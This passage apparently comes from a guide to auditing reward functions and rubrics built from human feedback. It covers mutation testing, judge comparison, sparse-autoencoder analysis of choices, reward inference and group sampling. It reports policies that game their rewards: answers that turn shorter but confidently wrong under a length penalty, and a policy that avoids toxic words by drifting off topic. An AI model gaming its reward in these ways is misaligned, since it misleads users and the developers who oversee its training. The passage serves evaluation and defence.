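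Stable scores under rewording are a good sign only if they also distinguish good responses from bad ones. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges scored answers to several groups of questions, and their repeated scores varied least in the group without a rubric. The paper's explanation is that a judge's scores are very stable if it gives every answer the same score, such as 0.85.

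Passing these tests shows that the feedback has an effect, but not that the effect is helpful. *LocusRL* (2026) trained agents to play competitive games, with rewards for individual moves in some versions. Agents rewarded only for the final result won 57.2% of their games. Adding move rewards with the correct signs lowered this to 46.7%, and reversing the signs lowered it to 2.8%.

### Testing code with deliberately wrong variants

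A developer can also check the tests for reward code by changing the code and seeing whether the tests fail, which is called mutation testing. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a tool adds small faults to a program to create "mutants," then calculates the share that the tests catch. This share, the mutation score, measures the quality of the tests. If the tests still pass after a minus sign in the reward function is flipped, passing them is weak evidence that the function is correct.

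The most useful mutants run without errors but do the wrong thing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built many of them in *SemOPT*, for optimization models rather than rewards. A language model reads a written problem, such as how much of each food to buy, and writes code that a solver uses to calculate the best plan. The difficulty is similar to that with rewards, because the code can run and still misstate what the person asked for. When a language model reviewed its own failed programs three times, it fixed 66.7% of the errors that stopped a program from giving an answer but only 21.4% of the errors in meaning.

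SemOPT has ten ways to introduce an error into a program's meaning. Some change the variables, for example by allowing fractions where the problem needs whole numbers. Others change the goal, by swapping minimum for maximum, flipping a sign or dropping a term. The rest change the constraints, for example by reversing an inequality or deleting a limit. The researchers discarded altered programs that failed to give an answer. They used the remaining ones, along with wrong programs that a language model had written on its own, to train a small model to recognize code that matches its problem.

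On three benchmarks, this checker scored a correct program above an incorrect one 74% to 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% before training. In one example, it gave a program a score of 0.72 for a problem that required whole numbers of food items. When the researchers changed only the problem text, so that it allowed fractions, the score fell to 0.41.

Zhou and colleagues also found programs that gave the right answer even though they misstated the problem. One problem called for investing exactly 200,000 yuan, but the program allowed any amount up to that. The answer was still correct because the best plan happened to use the full amount. A reward function can likewise produce good behavior on every request a developer tries and still fail on others.

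To apply this to the complaint about the business summary, suppose the reward code subtracts 0.01 for each word over 300 and adds 1 if the draft states the risks. The developer writes three tests and plants three faults:

| Planted fault | Test 1: 250 words beats 900, both with risks | Test 2: risks beat no risks, both 250 words | Test 3: 280 words with risks beats 200 without |
|---|---|---|---|
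| Length penalty has the wrong sign | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Bonus for risks is missing | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Code counts characters, not words | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The first two tests catch two of the three faults, for a mutation score of 67%. They miss the last fault because counting characters still ranks short drafts above long ones. The third test catches it because, at six characters per word, the faulty code gives −12.8 to the 280-word draft with risks and −9 to the 200-word draft without them.

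Mutation testing covers only the faults that someone thought to plant, and the tests need a correct answer key. In *LocusRL*, all 9,954 stored reward scores from a language model passed the structural checks, but only 79.8% pointed in the right direction. The model gave positive scores to 556 avoidable errors. When the researchers worked through the possible next moves, they also found mistakes in their answer key.

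### Comparing several interpreting models

A developer can give the same feedback to models from different companies and compare the artifacts they produce. It is best to compare how the artifacts rank a shared set of responses, since two rubrics can use different words but reward the same things. Disagreements can show the developer what to ask the user. For example, if one model turns "too long" into a limit of 300 words and another into a limit of 450, the user probably didn't make the limit clear.

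Agreement between models is much weaker evidence. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained partly on a public Anthropic dataset of human choices about helpful and harmless answers. The reward model contradicted the human choice in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, which was trained independently, judged the same pairs. It agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the human choice both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those where the reward model contradicted it both times. Someone who compared the two models only with each other would often have taken a shared disagreement with people as confirmation. Some of these pairs were ambiguous, however, so the models may sometimes have had the better answer.

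Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they lack the same information. The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared erred in the same direction relative to human raters when a criterion's meaning seemed to depend on outside knowledge, such as how well other language learners write. The raters could supply that knowledge, but adding more models wouldn't.

### Describing the choices with a sparse autoencoder

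Two other checks bypass the interpreting model, one by analyzing the human choices directly and the other by analyzing the trained policy. Movva and colleagues analyze the choices with a sparse autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses a long list of numbers into a few active features, then tries to rebuild the list from them. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to represent something recognizable. The method works as follows:

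1. An embedding model converts each of two responses into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a program subtracts one list from the other.
2. The sparse autoencoder describes the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes it, for example as "uses emojis." Another model applies the description to new pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature's activity.
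4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

A language model still names the features, so a name can be wrong. But the regression on human choices determines which features matter.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. The features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.766. In the Community Alignment dataset, some people had explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

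The method also found a problem in the votes from Chatbot Arena, where refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. Training a reward model on the changed labels raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and barely changed other scores. The researchers deliberately overrode the voters' choices, but anyone can inspect the change.

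An auditor could compare the list of features with a rubric to look for missing and invented criteria. However, the features are only correlated with people's choices. In Community Alignment, a response's chance of winning was 34 points lower when it emphasized sustainability. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A rubric that penalized every mention of sustainability would fit these choices but misstate the reason for them.

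Like any analysis of choices, the method also can't detect preferences about things that never vary between the responses.

### Inferring a reward from a trained policy

*The Alignment Auditor* infers which rewards could explain a trained policy's behavior. For each prompt, the researchers collect one response from the policy after training and one from the model before training, and treat the trained policy's response as the preferred one. They model the reward as a weighted sum of numbers describing each response, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to relate rewards to preferences. Many different weights can explain the same behavior, so the method uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability distribution over them. It updates this distribution over five rounds, adding new pairs in each.

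The main tests used models with up to about 1 billion parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. An automatic toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. For the largest model, the distribution narrowed in every round. The method's uncertainty was also higher for text unlike the examples it had learned from, so an auditor could use it to identify where not to trust the inferred reward.

The researchers then used the inferred rewards to retrain the original model. The policy trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. The published version of *The Alignment Auditor* reports that the method also worked for a helpfulness preference.

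Comparing the inferred reward with a person's own ranking of new responses would test the translation better than checking whether the distribution is narrow. More data will usually narrow the distribution even if the true reward is not a weighted sum of this kind, so a narrow distribution does not prove that the inferred reward is correct.

### Why fixed data can't certify a reward

A literal translation of the feedback "too long" is a length penalty. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (May 2026) showed how such a penalty can backfire. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths.

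| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. This is probably because caveats take up words and reward models tend to favor answers that sound confident. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have counted the penalty as a success.

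Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Removing one way to earn undeserved reward pushes the policy toward another.

Testing the corrected reward more thoroughly on a fixed set of responses would not solve the problem, because the result of training also depends on the policy's starting point. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, the best policy for a reward R is

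$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the drift penalty. This invented example uses a β of 0.5 and gives two starting policies the same corrected reward:

| Type of answer | Corrected reward | True reward | Policy A, before | Policy A, after | Policy B, before | Policy B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with caveats | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% | 45% | 5% |
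| Correct and direct | 2 | 2 | 50% | 88% | 45% | 36% |
| Wrong but confident | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 59% |
| Average true reward | | | 1.50 | 1.88 | 1.35 | 0.77 |

Policy A never writes confident wrong answers, so training improves it. Policy B sometimes writes them, and after training they are its most common type of answer. Any test that scores these three types of answer in fixed proportions gives this reward the same result whichever policy is being trained, so the result is wrong for at least one of them.

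Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version. They constructed four starting policies for which every possible score on the fixed data is identical, even if the score uses the true reward. Yet after training, one case is a clean success, one is a success with a side effect, one has moved the bias elsewhere and one has overcorrected. The result also covers distances between reward functions when they are measured on fixed data. Such tests can still detect bad rewards, but a reward that passes them isn't guaranteed to be good.

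The missing evidence has to come from policies that have been optimized for the reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting policies and measuring both answer quality and features that the correction didn't target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward can substitute for training and takes less compute. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting biases in preference learning reported all of this evidence, and even a full report would cover only the side effects that someone chose to measure.

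### Showing people the resulting behavior

A person who sees what an artifact rewards can decide whether they endorse it. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an invented example in which a user wants a new column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the others. The rubric requires that no other sheet is modified, but if an attempt changes the formatting on the other sheets, some judges would count that as a modification and others wouldn't. People notice this ambiguity only when they read the rubric alongside attempts that differ.

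The developer of a writing assistant can show the user drafts from a policy trained on the artifact next to drafts from one trained without it, without saying which is which. The drafts should include those with the highest rewards, where reward hacking is most likely to appear.

People can miss problems, however. In the length-penalty experiment, readers might well have preferred the shorter, more confident answers, because detecting the loss of accuracy required an answer key.

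### How many translations to check

Suppose reviewers compare 300 randomly chosen translations with the original remarks and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This assumes that they catch every error in what they review. If they miss half, the limit is about 2%.

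An entire viewpoint can still disappear at the next step, when the interpreting model merges people's wishes into one rubric. Suppose 95% of users want bulleted lists and 5% want paragraphs. The model records each person's wish correctly, so the reviewers find no errors, but it then produces a rubric that rewards lists. When the developer tests the rubric on 300 random users, it agrees with about 285 of them, or 95%, and the disagreements with the other 15 look like ordinary noise.

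Sampling by group makes the omission obvious:

| Sample | Agreement, users who want lists | Agreement, users who want paragraphs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 users at random | 285 of 285 | 0 of 15 | 95% |
| 150 users from each group | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 95%, weighted by group size |

In this example, the developer could also have found the problem by splitting the random sample by group. That doesn't work for rarer views. If 0.5% of users hold a view, a random sample of 300 users has a 22% chance of including none of them.

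To limit the error rate in each of G groups to p, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold, the number of error-free checks per group is

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/G)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For one group and a limit of 5%, this gives 59 checks. For six groups, it gives 94 each, or 564 in total.

Evaluators should define the groups from the raw feedback, because the artifact won't include views that the interpreting model dropped. It also helps to ask people whether they think their own view is unusual, since a program that looks for unusual views may flag mostly different people, as in the study of opinion summaries. Evaluators still need a random sample to catch problems in groups that nobody thought to define.

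### An audit procedure

An audit should start with simple tests, so that nobody trains a policy on a reward that one of them would have ruled out. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, describes one such test for rewards from a judge. The test compares how much scores differ between responses with how much they vary when the judge rescores the same response. According to the report, passing this test doesn't replace comparison with expert preferences or validation in training.

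1. Decide whether the translation should be faithful to people's words, to their intentions, or to what they would endorse after seeing the results. Define the groups and set aside some feedback from each before the interpreting model sees any.
2. Check that the artifact runs and that its scores vary more between responses than between repeated runs. For code, plant faults and improve the tests until they catch them.
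3. Plant known preferences of different strengths in artificial feedback and record which ones the interpreting model recovers. Then reverse, delete and reword real feedback and see whether the artifact changes as it should.
4. Have reviewers compare a sample of individual translations with the original remarks, group by group. Check any merging step separately.
5. Predict the choices that were set aside, and report the results by group. Include the accuracy without the artifact and how often people repeat their own choices.
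6. Compare the artifact with those from other interpreting models and with features extracted directly from the choices. Ask the users about the differences.
7. Optimize at least two starting policies for the reward. Measure the quality of their responses and any side effects, and compare the reward inferred from their behavior with people's own rankings.
8. Show people from every group the resulting behavior, without saying which policy produced it, and ask them again after they have used the system for a while.
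9. After any change to the artifact, the judge or the starting policy, repeat the tests that the change could affect, using new feedback for the predictions.
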